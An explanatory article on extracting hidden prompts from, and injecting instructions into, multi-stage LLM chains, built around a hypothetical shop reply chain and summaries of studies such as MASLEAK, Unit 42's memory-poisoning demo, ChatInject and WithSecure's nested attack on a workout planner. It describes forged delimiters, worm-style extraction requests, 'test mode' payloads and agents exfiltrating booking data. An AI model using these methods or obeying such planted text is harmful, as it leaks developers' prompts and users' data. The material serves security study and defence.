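An attacker can also ask for the prompt in several ways and check whether the answers agree. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that chooses among 28 extraction strategies and learns which ones work on each target. They counted an extraction as successful if the answers were similar enough, and by that standard it succeeded on all 41 models they tried. But only 2% of the extracted prompts were verbatim, and 68% amounted to a basic identity and generic guidelines. Eleven of the models named the wrong company as their developer, six of them persistently, so answers can evidently agree and still be wrong.

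Researchers in the same study tested whether an instruction can protect a prompt, using four models from around the end of 2025 and prompts they already knew. They scored how close the extracted text was in meaning to the real prompt, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.72 with no protection and 0.68 when the prompt included an order not to reveal it, though for Claude Opus 4.5 the order raised the score slightly. A detailed description of known attacks lowered the average to 0.59.

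### Prompts inferred from output

An attacker can also infer the prompt from an application's normal outputs. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov did this in 2024 with output2prompt. They trained a separate model on many prompts and their outputs, so that it could generate the prompt that probably produced a new set of outputs. The attack uses ordinary queries, which contain nothing for the target to refuse.

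Anyone could try a simple version of this on the shop without writing a review. Its published replies never exceed 60 words and never contain an exclamation mark, so an observer could infer two of the rules in p2. The observer couldn't tell from the replies that these rules are in a second prompt, because a single call with all the shop's instructions in one template might produce much the same text. *Agent Harness Distillation* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states this limit formally for multi-agent systems: if two hidden designs give the same output for every query, an observer who sees only outputs can't tell which one is running. Inferring rules this way can be enough to imitate an application, but it is much less useful to an attacker who needs to know how a template marks the end of the draft.

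Longer prompts and filtered outputs make extraction harder. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested extraction attacks on a GPT-4o chatbot with 150 system prompts, from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. The prompts that output2prompt recovered were on average 41% similar in meaning to the real ones and contained only 0.3% of the structural keywords, such as names of tools and rules of behaviour. The researchers' own attack, ExtraHerO, starts from an outline of a typical system prompt, compares each answer with the outline and uses the gaps to write the next query. Its recovered prompts were 75% similar in meaning and contained 31% of the structural keywords.

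Li and colleagues also used a script to remove the model's reasoning and its record of tool calls, so that the user saw only the final answer. An existing attack, output2prompt, then recovered less. On six agents that operate a phone, browser or computer, it recovered no structural keywords from five and about 4% from the sixth, while ExtraHerO recovered between 4% and 77%. A second prompt that rewrites everything may obscure the first prompt in a similar way, though the study didn't test that.

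A recovered prompt can score high on similarity to the real one even when it reverses the rules. In an example from the same study, the real prompt instructs an agent to access the user's calendar and summarise upcoming events, while a false version instructs it to refuse both. The false version still scores 84% on one common measure of overlap and 97% on another, because most of the words are the same.

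### Prompts written into a form field

A chatbot can reveal its system prompt through a form it fills in, even if it can't write freely in the chat window, a restriction some developers use to prevent leaks. The security company Praetorian tested an assistant of this type, which helped administrators add users and search for devices. The model interpreted each request and filled in a form, while the chat window showed only fixed messages. Praetorian's *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives* describes how its tester asked the assistant to add a user whose email address was the start of the model's instructions, in an encoded form. The chat window displayed the usual message, but the email field contained the opening of the system prompt.

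The field cut off anything beyond about 100 characters, so the tester repeated the request with a different starting point each time and joined the pieces. The shop's second prompt is about 140 characters long, so it would take two requests.

When a chain's second call converts text to JSON, any field that accepts free text can expose part of a prompt to anyone who can read the field. Praetorian recommends checking that each field contains the right kind of value, such as a valid address in an email field. This check keeps prompt text out of the email field, but not out of a field meant for a written reply.

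### Requests carried through the chain

Wang and colleagues designed an attack called MASLEAK for someone in the same position as the shop's reviewer, but targeting chains and networks of several agents. Each agent sees only the output of the agents directly before it. The method borrows from computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next.

The attacker's text contains a request, a form and an instruction to copy. The request is for the model reading it to write down its name and part of its configuration, such as its task instruction. The form has one entry already filled in for an invented agent, plausible for that kind of application. The instruction is to repeat the whole block in the output. If the first agent complies, the second agent receives the block with one real entry and the same request. By the end of the chain, the form should have an entry from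 every agent. The attacker sends several versions and keeps only the text that the answers have in common, which removes some of what the models made up.

For any one agent, the attack has to get there, make the agent reveal something, and bring the result out:

P(extract) = P(propagate) × P(leak) × P(retain)

P(propagate) is the probability that the request reaches the agent. P(leak) is the probability that the agent then reveals the information, and P(retain) is the probability that the information survives every later agent and appears in the final output. Multiplying them is correct if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

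These are invented numbers for the shop:

| Target | P(propagate) | P(leak) | P(retain) | P(extract) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1, first prompt | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| p2, second prompt | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.24 |

The attacker writes directly to the first call, so a request for p1 always reaches it, but the leaked prompt must then pass through the second call's edit. A request for p2 has to pass through the first call to reach the second. In this example, p2 is harder to extract only because a request is less likely to pass through the first call (0.3) than a leaked prompt is to pass through the second (0.5). If the first call copied long passages of the review into its draft, p1 could become the harder one to extract.

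An attacker can also try repeatedly. With a 0.24 chance of success each time, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 94% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because if one such request fails on the first call, the next will probably fail too. Ten strange reviews of a kettle might also attract attention. MASLEAK typically needed fewer than ten queries per application.

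Wang and colleagues tested it on 810 synthetic applications in software, finance and medicine. Each had three to six agents arranged in a line, a star, a tree, a random network, or a complete network, where every agent is connected to every other. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B.

The study's main result is an average success rate of 87% for system prompts and task instructions. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's average similarity score, because that model averaged 0.85 for system prompts and 0.89 for task instructions. Across all four models, the average similarity is 0.79. The average is 0.64 on a stricter measure, which counts a prompt as recovered only if its real wording appears in the extracted text. Most of the shortfall came from attempts that returned nothing usable. When GPT-4o did return a system prompt, the average similarity was 0.99.

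Applications with agents in a line most closely resemble a two-step chain. The table gives the share of these applications' task instructions that MASLEAK recovered word for word. A task instruction corresponds roughly to what the shop's developer wrote in p2.

| Model | Software | Finance | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.7% | 81.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 55.6% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
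| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.5% | 72.5% | 47.6% |

The Qwen figure for software is doubtful because most of the scores reported with it are identical to GPT-4o's scores for tree-shaped software applications. The range is wide even without it. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4o leaked more than GPT-4o-mini and suggest that more capable models are generally more vulnerable. All four models date from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to current models.

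No application in the study had only two agents. The attacker's results got gradually worse as the number rose from three to six, which suggests that two would be easier to attack. However, the shop's second call has a narrow job and an instruction to return only the edited reply, so it is unlikely to return a long form full of agents' names.

Attacks designed for a single model did very badly, even after the researchers added basic instructions for copying and keeping the text. On a smaller set of applications running GPT-4o-mini, the best of these attacks recovered 2.3% of task instructions word for word, compared with 72.7% for MASLEAK. Without a filled-in example of the form, MASLEAK's scores all fell below 0.35, and one example worked better than several.

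The researchers also tested MASLEAK on applications from two real platforms, CrewAI and Coze. They ran ten of CrewAI's published examples on their own machines and recruited PhD students to design ten applications for Coze, a service for building and hosting AI applications. MASLEAK recovered about 83% of task instructions word for word on CrewAI and 81% on Coze, but failed almost completely on a CrewAI application for writing screenplays. These tests show that the attack works on the platforms' software, but not that it gets past a vendor's own precautions, because none of the applications was another company's live product.

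Common defences against prompt injection had a modest effect. Using delimiters to mark where the data begins and ends reduced exact recovery of task instructions from 73% to 67%. Repeating the task after the data reduced it to 62%, and adding a warning about malicious users reduced it to 61%. One detection method gives a model the suspect text with a simple instruction and flags the text if the model doesn't follow the instruction. It missed 82% of attacks. Another method, which looks for statistically unusual text, missed 72%. The 72% figure is hard to interpret because the tool that Wang and colleagues name for the calculation only splits text into tokens and can't measure how unusual it is.

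They didn't test the most obvious check, comparing the final output with the application's own prompts before releasing it. A reader suggested this to swyx in 2022. It should catch a form with p2 written out in full, but swyx pointed out that a model can rephrase a prompt, and a simple comparison would also miss an encoded copy like the one in Praetorian's email field.

### Newer systems

Later research has mostly moved from fixed chains to agents that decide how to divide up a task. An attacker may first want to know which stages exist. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) used only outside queries to reconstruct the arrangement of agents in three frameworks running GPT-4o. Its combined score for finding the agents and the links between them stayed above 0.89 out of 1 in every setting. In a pilot experiment, *FlowSteer* (2026) added only a harmless request to state which kinds of expert the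 task required, and the final answers described roles that closely matched the ones the system had assigned internally.

Some companies now hide more of what passes between agents. For example, OpenAI's Codex can encrypt its record of the tasks that its main agent gives to subagents, so users can't read them in their local logs. Cui and colleagues argue that an attacker can still learn the same things from the final response. They cast doubt on the information an agent has been given, to encourage it to call on subagents and tools, and then ask it to summarise how it did the work. They run each task several times and keep the details that recur. This recovers roles, tools and the order of work without needing the exact wording of any prompt.

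The clearest recent case of an earlier stage extracting a hidden later prompt is Claude Code, then running on Claude Opus 4.5. Its main agent hands narrower jobs, such as exploring files, to subagents with their own prompts. Zheng and colleagues asked the main agent for its system prompt and immediately got all 6,973 tokens. The subagents refused when the main agent passed on the same request. The researchers then told the main agent to use an extraction strategy, and it got the subagents to disclose their prompts. The prompt recovered from the file-exploring subagent had a similarity of 0.94 to the one in the decompiled package. Claude Code's main agent could try something else after a refusal, but the shop's first call writes only one draft and never receives the second call's response.

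Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, adapted MASLEAK to a film recommender in which agents represent users and films. The agents ran on Qwen3-235B, a newer model than any in the original study. After each interaction, an agent adds a summary to its memory. Hu and colleagues relaxed the summarisation prompt to preserve structured blocks of data, presumably because ordinary summaries broke up the form that MASLEAK relies on. An attacker trying to extract the second prompt of a chain would face the same obstacle if the first call summarised its input.

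## What knowledge of the second prompt makes possible

Suppose the shop's attacker knows the second prompt word for word. They still can't write to the second call directly, because it receives only the draft. But they can now work backwards from a public reply containing BANANA to a draft that would keep the word through the edit, and then to a review likely to produce that draft.

Anyone with p2 and access to the same model can also rehearse the attack by running the second call on invented drafts to see which ones keep the word, without posting a review. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes an attacker who gets only one attempt at a victim's personal assistant and therefore practises on a local stand-in. That attacker has to guess the victim's model and custom rules, while the shop's attacker, knowing p2, would have to guess only the model and the first prompt.

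### What the shop's template gives away

A long review tends to produce a draft over the 60-word limit, so the second call has to cut something, and a stray word is an obvious choice. An attacker who knows the limit would write a short review with one complaint, so that the draft needs no cutting.

p2 also shows what kind of content the edit is likely to keep. It asks for changes to length and tone, so the model will probably preserve anything that looks like a fact the customer needs. The attacker would therefore aim for a draft in which BANANA has a job to do, for example as a word to quote when writing to the support team. Removing it would then seem to make the reply less useful.

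The required format determines where the word has to go. Because p2 is an instruction to return only the edited reply, the model will probably drop any note before or after it, so BANANA must be inside the reply. If the second call returned JSON, the attacker would want to know which field the website displays, since customers wouldn't see the word in any other field.

Lastly, an attacker who knows p2 can choose wording that the model is likely to obey. In p2, the developer requests "house style" and lists three of its features, and the model has no other information about the shop's style. A line in the draft that looked like a fourth feature could pass for one of the developer's rules. This would be harder to arrange than the support-team version, because a style rule would be out of place in the customer reply that the first call writes.

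### Delimiter forgery

The shop's template marks the start of the draft with the label "Reply:" and doesn't mark the end. Suppose the developer improves it by putting the draft between an opening and a closing tag. An attacker who knows the tags can try to imitate them inside the draft, which is delimiter forgery. If it works, the second call receives text with this structure:

| Text, in order | Source | How the model may read it |
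|---|---|---|
| Opening tag | Template | Start of the draft |
| Ordinary reply | Draft | Part of the draft |
| Closing tag | Draft (forged) | End of the draft |
| Text worded like the template's rules | Draft | The developer's instructions |
| Opening tag | Draft (forged) | Start of more draft text |
| More ordinary reply | Draft | Part of the draft |
| Closing tag | Template | End of the draft |

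This resembles the SQL attack in which a typed quotation mark ends the username early. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) makes the general point that anyone can forge a marker that is only syntax, because nothing proves who wrote it.

For the attack to work in the shop's plain chain, the first call would have to copy this whole arrangement into a polite reply, which it is unlikely to do. The attack is much easier when the second prompt receives the outside text directly, as in a re-grounded chain.

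Forged delimiters can also introduce false data instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email whose body imitates the start of another email from a trusted sender. The model continues the user's task but is wrong about who wrote what. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the agent's data format. Against an agent running GPT-5.2 without added defences, 49.1% of 108 attacks with forged data succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 ordinary injected instructions. Training a model to ignore planted instructions evidently does little to stop it misreading where one piece of data ends.

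### A web page written for a later prompt

In October 2025, the security company Palo Alto Networks published a demonstration in which the attacker's text did nothing in the first call and took effect in a later one. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, named here after the company's threat research team, describes a travel assistant that Royce Lu and Jay Chen built on Amazon Bedrock Agents. The assistant could book trips and read websites. It also had a memory: at the end of each session, a model summarised the conversation, and the software added the summary to the assistant's instructions in later sessions. In symbols:

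r1 = M(p_live, u, w)

s = M(p_sum, u, w, r1)

r2 = M(p_live, s, u′)

Here u is the user's message, w is the web page the assistant reads, r1 is the assistant's reply, s is the summary, and u′ is a message in a later session. The templates for live conversation and summarising are p_live and p_sum. Because w appears in the second line as well as the first, the attacker's words reached the summarising prompt unchanged.

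The researchers used Amazon's default templates, which are public. The summarising template puts the conversation between tags, with rules before and after it. Within the conversation, the attacker controlled only the field containing the web page's text.

The attacker's page was a guide to US national parks, with a hidden payload below the visible text. The table shows the payload's structure. Its first part ended with a forged closing tag, so the conversation seemed to be over. The malicious instructions followed, in the same tagged style as the template. A forged opening tag then introduced an invented exchange between user and assistant that repeated those instructions, to make the model more likely to include them in the summary.

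Parts of the template probably helped. Its real rules follow the real closing tag, so the false ones were in a plausible place. The template also requires "at least" two topics, the user's goals and the assistant's actions, which leaves room for others. It also instructs the model to "NEVER forget any detail from the input conversation". Unit 42 doesn't test how much each contributed.

The attacker then persuaded the victim to give the assistant a link to the page. The assistant described the parks and showed no sign of the payload, which was unrelated to the victim's question. When the session ended, the summary included the usual two topics and a third, with a label such as "validation goal", that contained the attacker's instructions, and the software stored all three.

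Several days later, the victim came back to book a flight. The planted instructions had been stored and were now part of the assistant's system prompt. The assistant booked the flight and confirmed it as usual, and the victim saw nothing unusual. But the assistant also put the booking details into a web address on the attacker's server and requested that address with its web-reading tool. The instructions were meant to send out the user's conversation history this way.

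Lu and Chen ran the assistant on Amazon's Nova Premier v1 model with both templates unmodified and Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's filtering service, switched off. Amazon reviewed the work before publication. It welcomed the research but replied that Guardrails with the prompt-attack policy mitigates the problem easily and effectively. Unit 42 agrees that Bedrock's built-in protections can stop this attack and doesn't consider it a vulnerability in the platform.

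The demonstration shows that the whole sequence can work, but Unit 42 gives no success rate. It also didn't test a page written without knowledge of the summarising template, so we can't tell how much that knowledge contributed.

### Apple's Rewrite feature

A 2024 attack on Apple Intelligence comes closer to a comparison. Its Rewrite feature improves a user's text, as a second prompt would, but is offered as a separate feature. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence in MacOS 15.1 Beta 1 is vulnerable*, the developer Evan Zhou tried to make the feature answer a question instead, but a plain request to ignore the earlier instructions failed.

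Zhou then used the leaked macOS prompt files, which held the templates and the control tokens. Zhou wrote an input that ended the user's turn early, added a false system message telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and started the model's answer. This worked after some experimentation.

The leaked files clearly helped, but the test doesn't isolate their effect. The successful input differed from the failed one in several ways, and Zhou refined it over several attempts. The control tokens may also have mattered more than the wording of the Rewrite prompt. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* later covered both a different attack, which researchers disclosed in April 2026, and the protections Apple added in version 26.4 of its systems.

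### How exact the knowledge must be

Several experiments show that a forged delimiter can mislead a model even if it only looks similar to the real one. A forged quotation mark, by contrast, works against a database only if it is the right character.

In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested the markers that separate turns in a chat, using the same injected instruction on five open-weight models. With no marker in front of it, the instruction succeeded 62% of the time. Misspelled copies of the model's own markers raised this to 93.0%, and exact copies to 99.9%, so most of the gain came from text that merely resembled a marker.

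Exact copies of the markers mattered much more when the system message included a warning to treat the user's text as data. With this warning, the plain instruction succeeded only 4.1% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.0% on Ministral-3-8B, but exact markers succeeded 98.3% and 99.0% of the time. When Yang and colleagues changed the software so that the same markers reached the model as ordinary text, those rates fell to 50.0% and 23.3%. The warning had no effect on gpt-oss-20B but stopped nearly every attack on Gemma-4-31B.

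These markers have reserved special tokens, whereas a tag that the shop's developer invents is ordinary text. An attacker can copy such a tag exactly, but the copy has no special force because the original had none.

Choi and colleagues varied the punctuation of their forged data. On GPT-5.2, fake JSON succeeded 41.8% of the time with the default form of quotation mark, 38.8% with dollar signs in place of quotation marks, and 35.8% with parentheses in place of braces. The overall structure mattered more than the punctuation. Across six models, a complete fake object succeeded 31.3–43.3% of the time, and loose fake fields succeeded 11.8–20.0% of the time. Punctuation mattered more in fake lists of web page elements. On GPT-5.2, these worked every time with the correct brackets and 20.0–53.3% of the time with substitutes.

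Their clearest evidence that exact knowledge can matter comes from the ID numbers of web page elements. When the software replaced these numbers with random codes, attacks without the right code never succeeded, while attacks with it succeeded 60–100% of the time. The attacker wouldn't find the code in a leaked template, because the software generates it at run time.

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) compared plain-text payloads with payloads in the target model's own chat format and in other models' formats. The table shows success rates on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents. The last column is an average calculated from the paper's results for five or six of the other models' formats.

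| Target model | Plain text | Its own format | Other models' formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 17.5% | 54.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-oss | 0.3% | 51.4% | 4.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% | 7.9% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% | 1.6% |
| Grok-2 | 6.2% | 19.3% | 2.5% |
| Llama-4 | 1.0% | 19.0% | 7.4% |

The right format helped every model, and the wrong one usually helped little. The 93% for misspelled markers is consistent with this, since those were near copies of the model's own. Chang and colleagues likewise found that their attack still beat plain text after they randomly altered a tenth of the format's characters. A close imitation of the right format is therefore often enough. An attacker who doesn't know the model can also combine many formats in one payload, which beat plain text on all three models Chang and colleagues tried.

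Knowing minor details about an application helps an attacker less. *AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced the test, found that knowing the names of the user and the model raised an attack's success by 1.9 points, while wrong guesses weakened it significantly. A later experiment in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) measured the gain at 4.1 points.

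Attacks can also work on applications they weren't written for. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) tested contestants' attacks on an email assistant, unchanged, against a coding agent with a different system prompt and tools. The attacks succeeded 37.0% of the time on GPT-4o. *Neural Exec* (2024) uses a computer search to find strings that trigger injected instructions, for an attacker who doesn't know the application's task or how its template will hold the input. But this attacker normally has full access to the model's weights, which makes up for not knowing the prompt.

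Feedback from the target can help an attacker more than any of this. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested injections against seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49–4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could revise them in response to the agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5 and to 65.23% for GPT-5.5. The remaining five agents did worse, with rates between 78.81% and 95.41%. Some of the rise must come from having 64 chances instead of one. Even against Sonnet 5, attacks that only had to change the agent's answer, which is closer to the shop's case, succeeded on 40.57% of tasks.

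With a copy of p2, the shop's attacker can get this kind of feedback on the second call quickly and in private, instead of posting one review at a time and waiting for each published reply.

### A reusable attack on memory

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on what an attacker can do without knowing the prompt. The target is an assistant that remembers facts about its user. The attacker controls only a document that the user will give to the assistant, and wants the assistant to store a false fact, such as a preference for a certain brand. The attacker can't see the system prompt, the instructions for writing memories, the stored memories or the model's weights.

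The payload is a template with a slot for the false fact, so the attacker can reuse it in any document. The researchers developed it by trial and error on a stand-in model, GLM-4.7-Flash. Another model, Kimi-K2.5, proposed payloads and explained the failures. This produced 30 good candidates, and the researchers chose the one that did best in tests on two Claude models.

They then tried it on newer models, with 500 pairs of documents and false facts about the user's preferences, beliefs or life. Some assistants wrote their own memories. In other runs, a separate model managed the memory. The table shows how often the false fact was stored:

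| Model | Assistant writes memories | Separate model writes memories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% |

The last column matches the shop most closely. The separate model reads only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so the false fact must first appear in the reply, just as BANANA must first appear in the draft. For this test, Pulipaka and colleagues used a different payload, which asked the assistant to confirm the fact in its answer. To write that payload, an attacker needs to know that a later stage reads the replies, but doesn't need to know that stage's prompt.

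Rehearsal was important. When GPT-5.5 wrote its own memories, an older payload that hid the false fact in a fake user review succeeded only 4.2% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the new one. False facts meant to change an agent's actions were harder to plant, especially with Sonnet 4.6, which stored 6.5% of them. When a later session retrieved a planted memory relevant to an agent's task, the agent acted on it 60–89% of the time.

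The researchers also tried 20 versions of the payload on three models with no defences. Including a forged closing tag changed the success rate by less than five points on every model. The wording mattered far more. An explicit request to save the fact succeeded 95.8% of the time on Kimi-K2.6 and 97.5% on GPT-5.4, compared with 3.3% and 8.3% for an indirect mention. An attacker doesn't need a leaked prompt to learn this, since anyone can guess that an assistant with a memory will respond to a request to remember something.

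These figures make the attack look more universal than it was. On a subset of 100 cases, GPT-5.5 stored 97% of the false facts in a setup modelled on OpenAI's, but only 3% in one modelled on Anthropic's and 1% in one modelled on Google's. The payload uses the name of ChatGPT's memory tool, which may partly explain the difference. But the setups also differed in their warnings about suspicious content and in how they presented documents, either of which could also have contributed.

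One experiment compares attacks made with and without sight of a defence. Pulipaka and colleagues added protective instructions to the system prompt, then developed a second payload with that defence in place on the stand-in model. These are the success rates for two defences, a set of optimised instructions and a set of tags that label documents as untrusted:

| Model | Instructions, original payload | Instructions, adapted payload | Tags, original payload | Tags, adapted payload |
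|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 69.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2% | 15.2% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 6.2% | 64.6% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.4% | 25.2% | 78.8% | 67.4% |

Both defences stopped both payloads completely on Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Kimi and DeepSeek, the optimised instructions were far weaker against an attacker who knew the defence. That knowledge helped less against the tags, even though the adapted payload imitated them, and on two models the original payload did slightly better. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of knowledge from that of practice, because the attacker who had the defended prompt could also test against it repeatedly. (For DeepSeek's 25.2%, the study's text gives 21.8%.)

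### What secrecy buys

Keeping p2 secret mainly forces the attacker to explore. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that an attacker without the system prompt typically has to start with reconnaissance, and proposes measuring an attack by its probability of success. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of attempts needed is 1 divided by that chance. With invented numbers, if knowing p2 raised the shop attacker's chance from 5% to 25%, the average would fall from 20 reviews to four. The shop is more likely to notice 20 strange reviews than four, so secrecy gives it some time to react.

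This advantage disappears once someone obtains the prompt, and most prompts are easy to obtain. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sent known extraction requests to 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms, and 1,064 leaked their system prompts. About 52% of the developers whose applications leaked their prompts had included an instruction against leaking them.

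The leaked prompts rarely contained the details an attacker on a chain would most want. All of them showed the application's purpose and main rules, but only 5.1% revealed details of the workflow, such as how the application calls its tools and what goes in and out, and 0.8% revealed internal rules for resisting attacks. A second prompt may therefore stay hidden for longer than a chatbot's system prompt, particularly when an attacker can reach it only through another call, as in the shop.

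A second prompt usually stays the same from run to run, so an attacker who learns it once can use it in many attacks. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an injection that the attacker must tailor to the prompt they expect the user to send, and notes that it suits systems where that prompt is fixed and public. When developers keep a platform's default template, their prompt is fixed and public from the start.

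The shop loses little by keeping p2 private, but doing so wouldn't stop a review that makes BANANA look like useful information, because an attacker could think of that without reading the template. Secrecy would matter more if p2 contained instructions for spotting planted text. The results for Kimi show that such instructions can work well against an attacker who hasn't seen them and fail against one who has.

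## How one input can steer several stages

In the attacks on the shop so far, the review gets BANANA into the draft, and the word has to remain after the second call's edit. A review could also make the first call write an instruction into the draft, and the second call could follow it and add BANANA itself. In a nested attack like this, the input gives the first stage an instruction that contains the text of a second instruction to pass on. Capitella, who calls the technique multi-chain prompt injection, compares it to Russian dolls.

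Nesting is probably the worse choice for the shop's attacker. A nested instruction works only if the second call obeys a command in the text it is supposed to edit, whereas a word that customers can quote to the support team only has to look worth keeping. Nesting makes more sense in a longer chain, where a middle stage may have no room for the attacker's word, or where different stages need different instructions.

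### Three conditions at each handover

Every time one stage hands text to the next, a nested attack has to meet three conditions. The instruction for the next stage must survive, which means that it appears in the output in a form complete enough to work. The output must still parse, because the software between the stages often expects a particular format and stops if it can't read one. And the next stage must act on the instruction instead of treating it as data. In symbols, for each handover:

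P(handover) = P(survive) × P(parse) × P(act)

The attack's overall chance of success is the product of these conditional probabilities across all the handovers. If every condition held 90% of the time (an invented number), a nested attack would succeed 73% of the time on a chain of two stages and 39% of the time on a chain of four. The shop passes plain text from one call to the other, so parsing cannot fail, and an attacker has to meet only two conditions.

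The conditions are also in tension. A stage that drops its task completely to follow the attacker's instructions will probably stop writing in the format the software expects. The attacker therefore needs each stage to follow those instructions and still do roughly its normal job.

### The Workout Planner

Capitella's example is the Workout Planner, a sample application that WithSecure built to resemble ones it had seen in security testing. It uses GPT-4o and LangChain, a library for linking model calls. The user asks for an exercise plan, and four calls produce it:

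| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Example of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | The user's request | A fuller request, in a JSON field | A muscle-building plan with exercises, sets and repetitions, three days a week, never on Mondays |
| Routing | The rewritten request | The name of a destination | The plan stage, or "not supported" |
| Planning | The rewritten request | A plan in JSON | ID numbers of exercises, with numbers of sets and repetitions |
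| Summary | The plan | Free text for the user | A readable description of the week |

The application also puts the user's profile into the prompts so that it can adapt the plan to the person.

The developers relied on the planning stage for security. They meant the plan to contain only integers, which refer to exercises in a database. A list of integers can't hold a sentence, so an injected instruction should not be able to reach the summary stage. If an attack changed the plan's format, the application could detect this and discard the plan.

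But the application didn't throw it away. Here is a simplified plan, with invented field names, after an attack:

```
{
  "exercise_id": 14,
  "sets": 3,
  "repetitions": 10,
  "extra": "text chosen by the attacker"
}
```

This is valid JSON, and a program that looks for three integers will find them. The Workout Planner accepted the extra field and passed it to the summary stage. The integers-only rule was a request to the model, and nothing enforced it afterwards. A strict schema check would have rejected the plan.

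The chain also had an earlier weak point, the rewritten request. It is free text that later stages are supposed to carry out, as in IBM's automation system, so an injected instruction is less out of place there than in the shop's draft.

### The nested attack, stage by stage

The attacker's input opens with an irrelevant question about making ice cream and then claims that the application is in a test mode. In this supposed mode, the rewriting stage must return text supplied by the attacker word for word, in its usual JSON field. The JSON field keeps the output readable for the software, and the word-for-word requirement stops the model from paraphrasing the instructions for later stages.

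That exact text begins with a short, genuine request for a beginner's workout, followed by an instruction to the routing stage that only one destination is available in test mode. The routing stage names that destination. This handover is easier than the others because the router only has to return one name. The application then appears to send the rewritten request itself to the planning stage, so the router doesn't have to repeat the remaining instructions in its output.

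The planning stage produces an ordinary plan for the real request, but it also follows an instruction to add a text field whose name presents its contents as new, high-priority instructions. The summary stage reads the field, ignores its own task and returns only a harmless string containing WithSecure's name. Capitella now controls the whole summary and the added field, which the application also sends to the user's browser.

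Writing this input required knowing the name of the rewriting stage's JSON field, the name of the right destination, and that a later stage summarises the plan. Capitella knew all this because WithSecure wrote the application. An outsider would have to find it out, but the browser receives the plan's JSON, so they could see whether an extra field had got through, whereas the shop's attacker sees less of the draft.

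Extra fields are a problem in other applications too. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, put instructions in unvalidated fields and got them past an agent in 38% of attempts on the most vulnerable of three older models.

### Two attacks that failed

Capitella also tried two generic attacks of the kind testers send to chatbots. One asked for malicious code and told the model to return it in XML because JSON wasn't supported. The rewriting stage wrote the code as instructed, but the software expected JSON containing a rewritten request, so parsing failed, the chain stopped and the user saw an error.

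The other attack began with an innocent request to brainstorm ideas, followed by an order to ignore everything else and print a hateful sentence. The rewriting stage dropped most of this and produced a sensible request for home exercise routines. The routing stage then classified that request as unsupported, even though it was about fitness.

A tester who sees only the final output would record two failed attacks and might wrongly conclude that the application resists injection. The model complied with the attack that asked for code, which failed at the second condition, parsing. A small change, such as asking for the code inside the expected JSON field, might have got it past the parser. The attack with the hateful sentence failed at the first condition, survival, because the rewriting model didn't pass the instruction on. The developer would want to fix the first problem urgently and could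 be fairly pleased about the second result, but no one can tell the two apart from the final output alone.

Capitella points out that automated testing tools have this weakness. They send many separate adversarial prompts and judge each by the response, which suits a chatbot with one call. They don't tailor the prompts to the later stages' formats, so on a chain the prompts mostly produce errors. A developer with access to the logs can avoid the mistake by reading what each stage returned. It would also help to test the later stages separately, with text that a compromised earlier stage might produce.

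The error may be more useful to an attacker than to a careless tester. A "Not supported" reply suggests that the chain worked normally and rejected the request, while an error suggests that an earlier stage wrote text in the wrong format. An attacker who notices the difference learns that the first stage follows instructions in the input and that its output format needs fixing.

Changes made for reliability can also alter these results. Some applications, such as IBM's, try to repair output that doesn't parse. If the Workout Planner did this, the malicious code might reach the next stage in a valid JSON field. Parsing errors are a poor safeguard because developers have good reasons to eliminate them.

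### What the attacker gained

An attacker who controls the summary can show any message to whoever made the request. If the attacker made the request, the harm is small, perhaps an embarrassing screenshot. Capitella also mentions possible legal trouble, since an attacker who gets past the routing stage can use a fitness application to ask for advice on something illegal.

Capitella also used the extra field to run up costs, since providers charge by the token. The input told the planning stage to add a field containing the same two words 20 times. Those 40 words cost almost nothing, but a real attacker would ask for far more. The damage would depend on how much output the application allows and how many requests it accepts.

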